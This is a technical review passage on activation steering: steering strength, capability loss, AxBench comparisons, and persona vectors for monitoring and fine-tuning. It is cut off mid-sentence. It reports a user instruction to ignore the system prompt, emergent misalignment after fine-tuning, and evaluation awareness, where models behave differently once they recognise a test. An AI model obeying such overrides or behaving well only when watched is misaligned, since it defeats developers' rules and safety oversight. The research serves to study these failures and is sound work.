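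CCS needs examples of several other concepts, and it can remove only features that vary among them. If a nuisance feature appears only in the target's examples, CCS keeps it as part of the concept. Xenos and colleagues also scored each concept by its average, so it is still unclear whether CCS reduces the share of anti-steerable inputs.

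## How far contrastive activation addition can go before other abilities suffer

A steering vector can make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the target behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues checked this on MMLU, but only at multipliers of 1 and −1, so their results don't show where the damage begins. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, set a limit on how much ability a model may lose and looked for the multiplier that steers best within it. With a limit of 3 percentage points, most of the chosen settings stayed within it on new questions. But the limit covered only three tests, and the same settings made the models worse at mathematics.

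Raj steered the seven behaviours from the original CAA experiments in Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The same multiplier represents a different steering strength in each model, so comparing them requires a measure of strength that is consistent across models.

### Relative strength

A multiplier of 2 adds twice the steering vector, but how large a change this is depends on the length of the activation. Suppose the vector has a length of 5. If activations at one layer have a typical length of 20, a multiplier of 1 adds a quarter of that length. If they have a length of 100 at a later layer, it adds only a twentieth. Raj therefore reports

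relative strength = |multiplier| × (length of the vector) / (typical length of an activation at that layer)

Xenos and colleagues use a similar measure but divide by the length of each token's activation instead of a typical length. They point out that the same multiplier could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, towards concepts such as Paris. Before scaling, the steering vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size, so the same multiplier could be more than twice as strong in one model as in another. With a fixed multiplier, a fixed layer and a simple measure of the effect, larger models seemed easier to steer. Correcting any one of these three choices removed the trend,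 though the corrected results don't rule out a moderate increase in steerability with size.

The damage depends on how many tokens the vector is added to as well as on its relative strength. The anger vector in GPT-2 XL had a relative strength of about 10 and the text was still readable, but Activation Addition added it only at the first few tokens. CAA adds its vector at every token after the prompt, so a much smaller vector can do harm.

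### Why stronger steering eventually stops working

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, studied a simplified model in which the steering vector acts directly on the logits. Each token's logit then changes at a constant rate s as the multiplier rises, and the softmax gives

rate of change of p = p × (s − average s)

where the average weights each token's s by its current probability. A token gains probability only while its logit rises faster than this average. As the multiplier grows, the fastest tokens take up more of the probability and pull the average up, so nearly every other token eventually starts to fall.

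In an invented example of steering towards weddings, the logit of "house" stays at 2. The logit of "ceremony" starts at 0 and rises by 2 per unit of multiplier, and the logit of "bride" starts at −3 and rises by 3 per unit.

| Multiplier | house | ceremony | bride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 2 | 9% | 67% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 27% | 73% |

At a multiplier of 2, the model is likely to write about weddings and can still produce a range of words. At much higher values, it would write "bride" whatever the context. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the probability of most tokens, like that of "ceremony", rises to a peak and then falls, and that words from the target concept peak later than others. This suggests that a middle range of multipliers is useful. They report that experiments on eleven language models support these predictions, although in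 a real model the vector passes through further layers before it reaches the logits.

The position of the peak depends on the text so far, so a single multiplier will be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. This may contribute to the variation between inputs that Tan and colleagues found.

### Choosing a multiplier within a limit

Raj split the questions for each behaviour into three sets, one for making the vector, one for choosing the settings (validation) and one for the final test. The sets had 900, 300 and 300 questions for sycophancy, but only 204, 68 and 68 for corrigibility. The procedure has five steps.

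1. Make a vector at every layer from the first part of the questions.
2. Choose the layer by its effect on the behaviour alone. Raj steered at every layer with multipliers of 1 and −1, then tried nine multipliers from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around the best one.
3. At the chosen layer, test every multiplier on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage).
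4. Discard every multiplier that might exceed the limit on any of the three tests. Of those that remain, keep the one that changes the behaviour most. If no multiplier is both safe and useful, leave the model unsteered.
5. Test the chosen setting on new questions, both for the behaviour and for the three abilities, without adjusting anything.

In step 4, a loss "might exceed" the limit if the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy includes a loss larger than the limit. For example, if the limit is 3 points, a multiplier that lowers MMLU accuracy by 1 point fails if the interval extends to a 4-point loss.

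The chosen layers were between 11 and 16 in the three 32-layer models and between 17 and 19 in Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers. The ability tests were not used to choose the layer, so another layer might have steered the model nearly as strongly while damaging its other abilities less.

### Results on new questions

Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions give 56 combinations for each limit. A setting passed if it clearly moved the behaviour in the intended direction on new questions and kept all three abilities within the limit, again judged by confidence intervals.

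| Limit on lost accuracy | Combinations with a usable multiplier | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

At the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 settings still steered the behaviour the right way, but only 9 kept all three abilities within 1 point. Four of Mistral's five settings passed at this limit, and none of Llama 2's three did. At 3 points, the number that passed ranged from 8 of 14 for Mistral to 12 of 14 for Qwen2.5.

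Raj warns that the low figure at 1 point may partly reflect strict confidence intervals rather than lost ability. For example, suppose that on a test of 1,500 questions, steering turns 45 correct answers wrong and 45 wrong answers correct. Accuracy hasn't changed, but the 95% interval for the change extends about 1.2 points either side of zero, so the setting fails a limit of 1 point and easily passes a limit of 3. Luck in the selection makes this worse, since some multipliers pass the first time only because the sample of questions suited them, and these are likely to fail on a new sample.

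The multipliers chosen on the validation questions had almost the same average effect on behaviour on test questions of the same kind. Across the 109 different settings chosen at any of the three limits, the probability of the intended answer moved by an average of 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the test questions. For individual settings, the two figures differed by 0.019 on average.

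These effects are moderate. The average effect for Llama 2 7B was 0.168. The original CAA vectors, applied at a multiplier of 1 with no limit on lost ability, moved the same model's answers by about 0.22 in each direction. The two experiments used different test questions, so the comparison is only approximate.

### Random vectors, shuffled labels and equal disruption

A vector might change a behaviour score simply by disturbing the model. Raj compared each of the 109 settings with three kinds of control vector, using 20 of each kind:

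- Random vectors of the same length as the CAA vector.
- Vectors made from the same contrast pairs, but with the positive and negative labels swapped at random in about half of them.
- Random vectors scaled to disrupt unrelated output as much as the CAA vector does.

The last control uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far steering moves the next-token probabilities from p to q:

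KL = Σ p log(p/q)

Raj measured divergence on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours and adjusted each random vector until its divergence was within 10% of the CAA vector's. This worked for about 95% of the vectors. The table shows the average movement in the intended direction.

| Model | CAA | Random, same length | Shuffled labels | Random, same disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.168 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.014 |
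| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.088 | −0.001 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.163 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.081 | 0.000 | −0.011 | 0.001 |

This shows that not every disturbance of the same size produces the effect. But averages near zero are weak evidence for anything more, because a control vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so strong effects in both directions would cancel out.

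A better comparison is how often CAA beat nearly all of the 20 controls. CAA did this against random vectors of the same length in at least 90% of settings on every model. With shuffled-label controls, it did so in 96% of settings on Llama 2 but only 53% on Llama 3.1. Raj treats these percentages as descriptive because 20 vectors are too few to estimate the extremes well.

Shuffled vectors are hard to outperform because they often still point partly along the real one. For example, if two pairs have differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), the mean is (2, 0). Randomly flipping the sign of each difference before averaging gives (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1) with equal probability, so a quarter of the shuffled vectors equal the original and a quarter are its opposite.

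More pairs make exact matches rare but do not remove the partial overlap. Flipping signs shrinks the part of the average along the original vector and the rest of the average at the same rate, so rescaling the vector to its old length restores both.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a CAA vector for reducing sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with controls matched for disruption. A quarter of the 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector. The four that had a larger effect than the real vector all had similarities above 0.8.

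None of the 320 random vectors outperformed the CAA vector. This shows that its direction matters, but not that only this direction works. Control vectors with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the CAA vector produced 73% of its effect on average. A vector can therefore pass the random-vector test even if it points well away from the best direction or contains much besides the intended behaviour.

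Luo and colleagues also tested what the vector against sycophancy had changed. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They scored answers in two ways on Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, the vector raised the score for correct answers when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it lowered that score when the user was right, which would happen if the vector made the model oppose the user in general. Controls with random or shuffled vectors could not have revealed this.

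### Damage outside the protected tests

Raj then tested the settings chosen at the 3-point limit on two abilities that the limit didn't cover. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by an average of 6.63%. The increase tended to be larger at higher relative strengths, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

On GSM8K, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points across 56 conditions. The fall was clear in only 14 of them, and the other 42 were inconclusive because the test used just 64 questions. For example, if steering turned ten correct answers wrong and four wrong answers correct, accuracy would fall by 9 points, but the 95% interval would run from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of 2. The average is more reliable than the result for any one condition, although all the conditions used the same 64 questions.

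The loss may be much larger on GSM8K than on MMLU because GSM8K requires the model to write out its reasoning. The vector is added at every token, so one error can make the rest of the reasoning wrong, whereas an MMLU answer is a single letter. Steering may instead harm mathematical ability in particular, and Raj's experiments do not show which explanation is right.

Steering one behaviour can also change another. Raj applied each vector at a relative strength of 0.2 and measured the other six behaviours. Steering with one vector tended to move another behaviour the same way if their vectors pointed in similar directions, but the correlation was only 0.29, too weak to predict individual side effects. The average change was largest about 42% of the way through the network, at 0.036, compared with 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths tested. Most of the layers chosen for steering in Llama 2,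 Llama 3.1 and Mistral were also around this depth, so the layers that steer best may also change other behaviours most.

Other steering methods also have side effects. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour, most of them forms of activation steering, on two Gemma 2 models. Stronger effects generally came with larger losses in language quality, task performance and safety. Some weak interventions slightly improved other abilities, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. This suggests that side effects come partly from what the vector represents, not only from disturbing the model's activations. Steering can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

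### Free text and unfamiliar questions

Most of Raj's results come from questions with two options. For free text, each model answered 24 questions per behaviour with the vector subtracted, absent and added. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol rated the answers from 0 to 4 without being shown which condition they came from.

Average sycophancy ratings rose with the multiplier, from 1.35 to 2.29 to 2.77. The average hallucination rating was 1.86 without steering and rose to about 2.08 whether Raj subtracted the vector or added it. That rise is small given about 90 answers in each condition, but there is no sign that subtracting the vector made the models more accurate. On two-option questions from TruthfulQA, however, subtracting the vector with the same settings had reduced false answers in three of the four models.

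With the hallucination vector added, 5 of Llama 3.1's 24 answers had not ended after 4,096 tokens, even though the setting had stayed within the limit on all three protected tests during selection. Raj removed 12 questions, all for Llama 3.1, from the ratings because of unfinished answers, so the ratings leave out some of the worst failures. Raj also did not check the ratings against human ones. In the SteerCheck experiments, a different automatic judge scored 0.56 on a measure of agreement with human raters, below the 0.80 that Luo and colleagues required.

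Sycophancy vectors partly carried over to a new topic. Raj made them from questions about language-processing research and tested them on political questions, then did the reverse. Steering moved the answers in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, and clearly so by statistical tests in 9. Vectors that had clearly worked on their own topic typically kept a little under half of their effect on the other topic.

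In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion with Llama 3 8B and 70B. They made CAA vectors from two-option questions and tested them on 540 new questions written to resemble what users ask. Steering made no obvious difference, apart from a faint trend at multipliers between −2 and 2.

The two results are compatible because Raj changed the topic and kept the two-option format, while Hao and colleagues changed both the content and form of the questions. Their test also relied on unchecked ratings, in this case from Llama 3 70B.

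Steering vectors can do more damage in a language other than the one they were made from, even when they steer about as well. Yang and colleagues made mean-difference vectors for Gemma 2 2B from English examples and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The vectors raised the target concept's score by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, about as much as in English. But relevance to the user's request fell by 0.61, compared with 0.27 in English, and fluency fell by 0.58, compared with 0.26.

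### Do larger models tolerate more steering?

Hao and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B showed more of the target behaviour at multipliers from 0 to 2, while the 70B model did so from 0 to 6. Both produced gibberish at multipliers above 10 or below -10. The 8B model's free text became incoherent much faster as the multiplier grew, and Hao and colleagues concluded that larger models are more resistant to damage from steering.

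Raw multipliers cannot establish that the 70B model is less sensitive to steering than the 8B model. Hao and colleagues describe the 70B model's curve as a horizontally stretched version of the 8B model's, but a lower relative strength at each multiplier would produce the same stretch even if both models were equally sensitive. Lower relative strength could also explain why *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that CAA had less effect on larger Llama 2 models, since a relatively shorter vector would cause both less steering and less damage.

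Their own MMLU results also suggest the opposite. The table shows the percentage change in score at a multiplier of 2, by the number of contrast pairs used to make the vector.

| Model | 1 pair | 3 pairs | 13 pairs | 89 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −30.7 | −4.8 | +3.6 | +3.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | −60.0 | −17.3 | −9.3 | −8.4 |

The larger model lost more in every column, at a multiplier well within its useful range. In both models, using more contrastive pairs greatly reduced the damage, probably because more of the unrelated features cancelled out. But even a multiplier of 1 raised the perplexity of the 8B model's normal answers on almost every topic tested.

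Other steering methods can also harm large models. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that changes selected features of a model's activations to produce a requested style. Averaged over 14 styles, the tool lowered MMLU accuracy from 64% to 46% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 86% to 73% on a 70-billion-parameter one. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method of steering towards honesty lowered Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU score by 16 points, because it also changed the model's activations on inputs that needed no correction.

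A fair test of how model size affects the damage would compare models at equal relative strength, or at an equal change in behaviour. Hao and colleagues leave finding the best ratio of vector length to activation length to future work. Raj measured that ratio, but only in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

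## AxBench: steering vectors compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering vectors with prompting and fine-tuning on the same concepts. It combines a method's effect and its damage in a single score, whereas Raj measured the two separately for vectors. Prompting scored highest, and mean differences, the kind of vector CAA uses, scored far lower. Some trained forms of steering have since scored higher than prompting on the benchmark's two models, but mean differences have not.

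### The concepts and the two tasks

The models are the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The benchmark tests two layers of each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, each z is the strength of that feature in the activation, and b is a constant. The network is trained to make the sum accurate while keeping nearly every z at zero. Training doesn't assign meanings to the features, so a language model afterwards reads texts that activate a feature and writes a label for it, such as "terms related to apple trees". AxBench uses these labels as its concepts. For each one, it supplies 72 responses that contain the concept and 72 that don't.

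In the detection task, a method has to recognise whether a text contains the concept. For a steering vector, each token's score is how far its activation points along the vector, and the text's score is the highest of these. The method's result is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In the steering task, the model answers ordinary user requests while working the concept into its answers. Each concept has ten requests, five for choosing the multiplier and five for testing it.

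### One score for effect and damage

GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a strong effect can't make up for a fluency rating of 0. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 0 for fluency, and another gets 2, 1 and 1. Both have an ordinary average of 1.33, but the first scores 0 and the second scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2.

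An answer without a zero scores at least 1. It follows that if a method averages 0.18, at least 82% of its answers failed completely on one of the three ratings. These are the original results at layer 20:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
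| Mean difference | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains small edits to its activations. AxBench also introduces its own method, ReFT-r1, which trains a single vector per concept for both tasks. This makes it the trained method in the table most similar to CAA.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

Mean differences did best at detection, averaging about 0.94, compared with about 0.70 for SAE features. Linear classifiers also averaged 0.94 at detection but scored only about 0.10 for steering. Li, Patel and colleagues found a similar result with the classifiers in inference-time intervention.

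Detection only requires ranking texts, so any feature that tends to accompany the concept helps. If the responses about apple trees also tend to give gardening advice, a vector that contains "gardening advice" will still pick them out. But adding the same vector while the model answers a question about tax pushes the answer towards gardening advice. Xenos and colleagues, who deliberately planted a topic that caused this kind of harm, also filtered ordinary AxBench vectors on three models. The filtered vectors scored 75% to 151% higher than plain mean differences.

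The tasks also treat tokens differently. A text can pass detection because of one telling token, while steering changes every token by the same amount. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured what a prompt does instead, by running the same response with and without the steering prompt and subtracting the activations. The prompt changed some tokens strongly and barely touched others. They then trained vectors whose strength depends on the token's own activation h:

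strength = max(0, w · h + c)

where training sets w and c. Compared with a constant strength, this raised the AxBench score from 0.504 to 0.618 on the 2B model but only from 0.633 to 0.667 on the 9B model. With a different training objective, which makes the steered activations imitate those produced by a prompt, the 9B model scored 0.900 with varying strength and 0.903 with constant strength.

A fixed vector added at one layer of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.322 when it was computed as a mean difference and 0.903 when it was trained. AxBench tunes the multiplier in both cases, so most of the gap probably comes from the difference in the vectors' directions.

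### Are the concepts too narrow?

CAA was designed for dispositions such as sycophancy, while most AxBench concepts are topics. A model can answer a tax question more or less sycophantically, but it has no natural reason to mention apple trees. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that concepts taken from SAE features are often very fine-grained, and that the benchmark samples its requests instead of writing them to test a given concept. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) notes that AxBench also covers only English.

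Results on dispositions are mixed. On the Big Five personality traits, Xenos and colleagues found that CAA scored the same as prompting on Llama 3.1 8B (75.2 out of 100), lower on Qwen3 8B (77.2 against 85.8) and higher on Gemma 2 9B (77.2 against 70.4). However, their prompt was one short instruction, and the unsteered models already scored between 61 and 68, which left limited room to distinguish the methods.

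Heyman and Vandeputte used more carefully prepared prompts for three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. They set each method's strength so that its text was as coherent as the prompted text, then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed the trait.

| Model | Prompting | Mean difference | One trained vector | Trained vectors at all layers, varying strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
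| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 28.9 | 57.4 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 30.2 | 50.1 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.6 | 34.8 | 48.8 | 83.9 |

Mean-difference vectors underperform here by about as much as they do on AxBench. AxBench's narrow concepts may make steering harder, but they don't explain the whole gap.

### Can the judge be trusted?

In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini writes the steering prompts and example responses, and it is also the judge that rates the answers. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found several answers that got 0 for the concept even though they were on the intended topic or very close to it. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher ratings than the judge on some scales, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another.

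A judge that is too strict with every method leaves the ranking intact. Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 AxBench answers, and the human scores ranked the methods in the same order as their automatic judge did. But their judge was a Qwen model, so this is better evidence for the scoring scheme than for GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

### Were sparse autoencoders treated fairly?

Jørgensen and Hansen object mainly to the labels, because a label written from the texts that activate a feature may not describe what the feature makes the model write. They relabelled features of Gemma 2 9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. They labelled a feature "baseball", for example, if it was active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They dropped rare tags and features with little influence on the output, kept the 50 best matches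 per site, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature.

At several sites, the features then scored about as high as LoRA did in AxBench, and far higher than the original SAE results. Prompting still did better, and its scores also rose, perhaps because "baseball" is an easier instruction to follow than many automatic labels.

The experiment shows that some SAE features steer well and that poor labels had hidden this. It doesn't show that SAEs can steer towards any concept a user chooses, because Jørgensen and Hansen picked the features most likely to work and then took the concepts from those features.

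### When prompting is the weaker option

Jørgensen and Hansen also remark that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. This gives someone who only wants the behaviour a reason to use a prompt. But users can also write instructions, which may contradict the developer's.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* by trying to keep concepts out of the answers. They scored answers as before but reversed the concept rating, so that leaving the concept out earned 2. On Gemma 3 27B without an attack, an instruction to avoid the concept scored higher (1.258) than a trained vector applied with a negative multiplier (1.031).

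They then used 20 rules resembling those in real system prompts, and had the user tell the model to ignore its system prompt. On the same model, the prompt scored 0.275 when placed before the user's message and 0.135 when placed after it, while the vector scored 0.734. The attack worked better on larger models, which follow both the developer's and the user's instructions more faithfully. It was designed to defeat prompts, and a vector adds no text that the user can tell the model to ignore.

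Developers can combine prompts with steering vectors. On a test of formatting instructions, Heyman and Vandeputte found that Gemma 2 9B complied 85.7% of the time with a prompt alone and 93.1% with a prompt and a trained vector, with almost no loss of coherence. The combination also often worked best in CAA's earlier tests with system prompts.

### Has the gap closed?

Wu, Yu and colleagues, some of whom had built AxBench, first tried training single vectors more carefully, varying the multiplier during training and tuning each method with 72 trial runs. With these changes alone, a vector scored 0.788 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.630 for ReFT-r1.

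They then developed RePS, which trains the vector on two responses to each request, one with the concept and one without. Training favours the response with the concept when the vector is added, and the other response when the vector's direction is removed from the activations. The score rose to 0.892, and at layer 10 of the 2B model the vector beat prompting by 0.756 to 0.698. In a smaller test of 100 concepts on larger models, the vector still scored below prompting, with 1.230 against 1.486 on Gemma 3 12B and 1.269 against 1.547 on the 27B model.

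Methods that do more than add one vector at one layer have scored higher. Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer version scored 0.871 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 on the 9B model, ahead of prompting on both. The scores rose because the answers expressed the concept more strongly, but on the 2B model the answers also became noticeably less relevant to the request.

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replaced the vector with a network, FLAS, that reads a description of the concept and works out a separate change for every token. It moves the activation in N small steps:

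h(k+1) = h(k) + (T/N) × v(h(k), time, concept)

Here v is the network's output and T sets the overall strength. If v were the same vector for every token and every step, this would be ordinary steering with T as the multiplier. Because v depends on the current activation, each of the three steps can move the activation in a new direction. With one step instead of three, the score on the 2B model fell from 1.015 to 0.837.

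FLAS trains on about 16,000 concepts and can then steer towards new ones from their descriptions. On concepts it had not seen, it scored 1.015 against 0.762 for prompting on the 2B model, and 1.113 against 1.091 on the 9B model. The 9B lead is small enough to be chance, since the 95% interval around the 2B score was about 0.05 either side. FLAS also takes a lot of preparation. Its network has 98 million parameters for the 2B model and 255 million for the 9B model, and on the 2B model it needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts to outscore prompting.

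Mean-difference vectors score lower than prompting even with the filter from Xenos and colleagues, at 0.78 against 0.97 on Llama 3.1 8B. Training can bring a simple vector close to fine-tuning, at least on a small model. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* reports scores of 0.867 for trained vectors and 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma 2 2B, but its protocol makes these scores hard to compare with the others.

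Only trained methods have beaten prompting on AxBench, and only on models with up to 9 billion parameters. A single trained vector beat it at one layer of the 2B model, while the methods that beat it on the 9B model act at every layer or use a separate network to compute the change. FLAS's advantage over prompting shrank from 0.253 on the 2B model to 0.022 on the 9B model as prompting improved, so it is doubtful that FLAS would stay ahead on a much larger model.

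## Contrast directions in monitoring, training and safety tests

On AxBench, mean differences were far better at detecting concepts than at steering towards them. So a direction that steers less well than a prompt may still be useful for measuring what a model is doing, or for changing it where a prompt has no effect. Researchers have used such directions to screen training data and to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired a much smaller model by writing such a direction into its weights.

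### Persona vectors: from a description to a direction

A persona vector is a mean difference for a character trait. *Persona vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and several other institutions, describes a pipeline that makes one from only the trait's name and a short description. The paper concentrates on evil, sycophancy and the tendency to hallucinate, with further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

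The pipeline has five steps. Some details come from *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, in which the education company DeepLearning.AI describes the work.

1. A second language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reads the description and writes pairs of opposed system prompts, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". It also writes 40 neutral questions, for example about how to treat animals.
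2. The model under study answers each question ten times under each system prompt.
3. GPT-4.1-mini rates the answers for the trait, and the pipeline drops those that don't do what their system prompt asked. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows the same recipe, keeps an answer only if it scores at least 50 out of 100 both for the trait and for coherence.
4. The model reads the remaining answers again, and the pipeline averages its activations over all the tokens of each answer, at one layer.
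5. It subtracts the average for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it.

CAA takes its activations from a single answer letter, so each letter has to stand for the target behavior equally often. A persona vector avoids this problem because it comes from whole free-text answers, and filtering by the ratings removes cases in which the system prompt had no effect. The vector can still pick up other features, for example if the evil answers are also shorter or angrier than the others.

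The pipeline is easy to repeat for other traits because a language model does the writing. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to 240 traits, including "speculative" and "acerbic", with 2,400 answers per trait in each direction. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) made a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B.

Adding the evil persona vector during generation made the model write about unethical acts, adding the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and adding the hallucination vector made it invent facts. Anthropic treats this mainly as a check that the vectors are causally connected to the traits. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt produces the same three traits far more strongly than adding the vectors does.

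### Measuring a trait by projection

To monitor a model, a developer leaves the activations alone and measures how far they point along the vector:

projection = (h · v) / |v|

If v is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the activation (1, 2) has a projection of (3 + 8)/5 = 2.2.

Anthropic measured the projection at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. The system prompts ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. When the projection was higher, the answer tended to show the trait more strongly, so the projection partly predicted what the model was about to write. But these system prompts encouraged or discouraged the trait quite openly. Detecting a slow drift towards sycophancy over a long conversation, one of the uses Anthropic proposes, is probably harder.

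Using one fixed vector as the measure is also a problem. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* recomputed trait vectors while the model played different personas, and found that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed materially across them. The vectors also differed in how well they steered the model and detected the trait. A vector made from the ordinary assistant may therefore become less accurate as the model moves away from that role, which is when a developer would most want to rely on it.

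The same measurement can screen training data. For each training sample, the researchers compared the answer in the dataset with the answer that the model would have given by itself:

projection difference = projection(training answer) − projection(model's own answer)

Here are two invented samples, measured along a sycophancy vector:

| Sample | Training answer | Model's own answer | Difference |
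|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |

The training answer in sample 1 is more sycophantic than the one in sample 2, but training on it should change the model little because the model would have written something similar anyway. Training on sample 2 moves the model further from its current behaviour.

Averaged over a dataset, this difference predicted fairly well which of the researchers' fine-tuning datasets would produce which traits. The researchers then computed it for samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots, and fine-tuned models on the samples with the highest differences, on those with the lowest and on a random selection. The high-difference samples increased the trait relative to the random selection, and the low-difference samples usually reduced it.

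This still worked after a language model had removed the samples that openly showed the trait, so the projection contains information that isn't apparent from reading the samples. For instance, requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector. Answers to underspecified questions promoted hallucination, which makes sense because a model has to fill in the missing details to answer them. The drawback is the extra computation, since in this form the method has to generate a new answer for every sample.

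### Adding an unwanted trait during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in other ways. Models trained to write insecure code, for example, also became malicious on unrelated topics, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. To study this, researchers built datasets that produce evil, sycophancy and hallucination in models. A model trained on one of these datasets, which contained only wrong answers to mathematics questions, showed all three traits.

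Their first remedy was to subtract the persona vector whenever the fine-tuned model generated text. This reduced the traits but also lowered MMLU scores, the kind of decline that Raj measured for CAA. Their other remedy, which they call preventative steering, was to add the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards.

Adding an evil vector to a model's activations during fine-tuning can keep the model from becoming evil. Fine-tuning changes the weights to make the training answers more probable. Suppose those answers are most probable when the activation has a projection of 4 on the evil vector, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights so that they add 4. If the developer adds 4 with a vector during training, the weights don't need to change in that direction, and the projection returns to 0 when the developer removes the vector.

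When the vector is subtracted after training, the weights have learned to add 4 and the vector takes 4 away. This works only where the two amounts match. On an unrelated task, the weights may add less than 4 while the vector still subtracts 4, which could explain some of the damage.

Anthropic reports that preventative steering limited the traits with little or no loss on MMLU. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Persona vectors* asked whether the method would do more harm on ordinary data, where there is no evil to prevent. The researchers replied that, in a preliminary experiment, they had fine-tuned a model on medical questions with correct answers while adding the evil vector at a multiplier of 3. That multiplier was strong enough to eliminate the evil trait when they trained on a version of the data with mistakes.

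| Model | MMLU | Medical answers with mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 72.4 | 12% |
| Fine-tuned, no vector | 68.8 | 4% |
| Fine-tuned, evil vector added | 72.3 | 4% |

The model still learned medicine with the vector applied, and the vector seems to have prevented the loss on MMLU. It is unclear why an evil vector would protect general knowledge when the training data is harmless, and the result may not replicate because it comes from a single preliminary run.

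Preventative steering also requires knowing which trait to prevent. A vector for evil does not protect against a side effect nobody has thought of, although developers can at least use the projection difference to check a dataset against a long list of traits before training starts.

### Tests that a model recognises

Safety tests put a model in an invented situation, such as one where it could blackmail somebody, and record what it does. When a model recognizes that the situation is invented, developers call this evaluation awareness. It makes the tests less informative, because the model may behave differently when it believes the situation is real.

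For example, take a model that misbehaves in 10% of situations it treats as real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, the measured rate is

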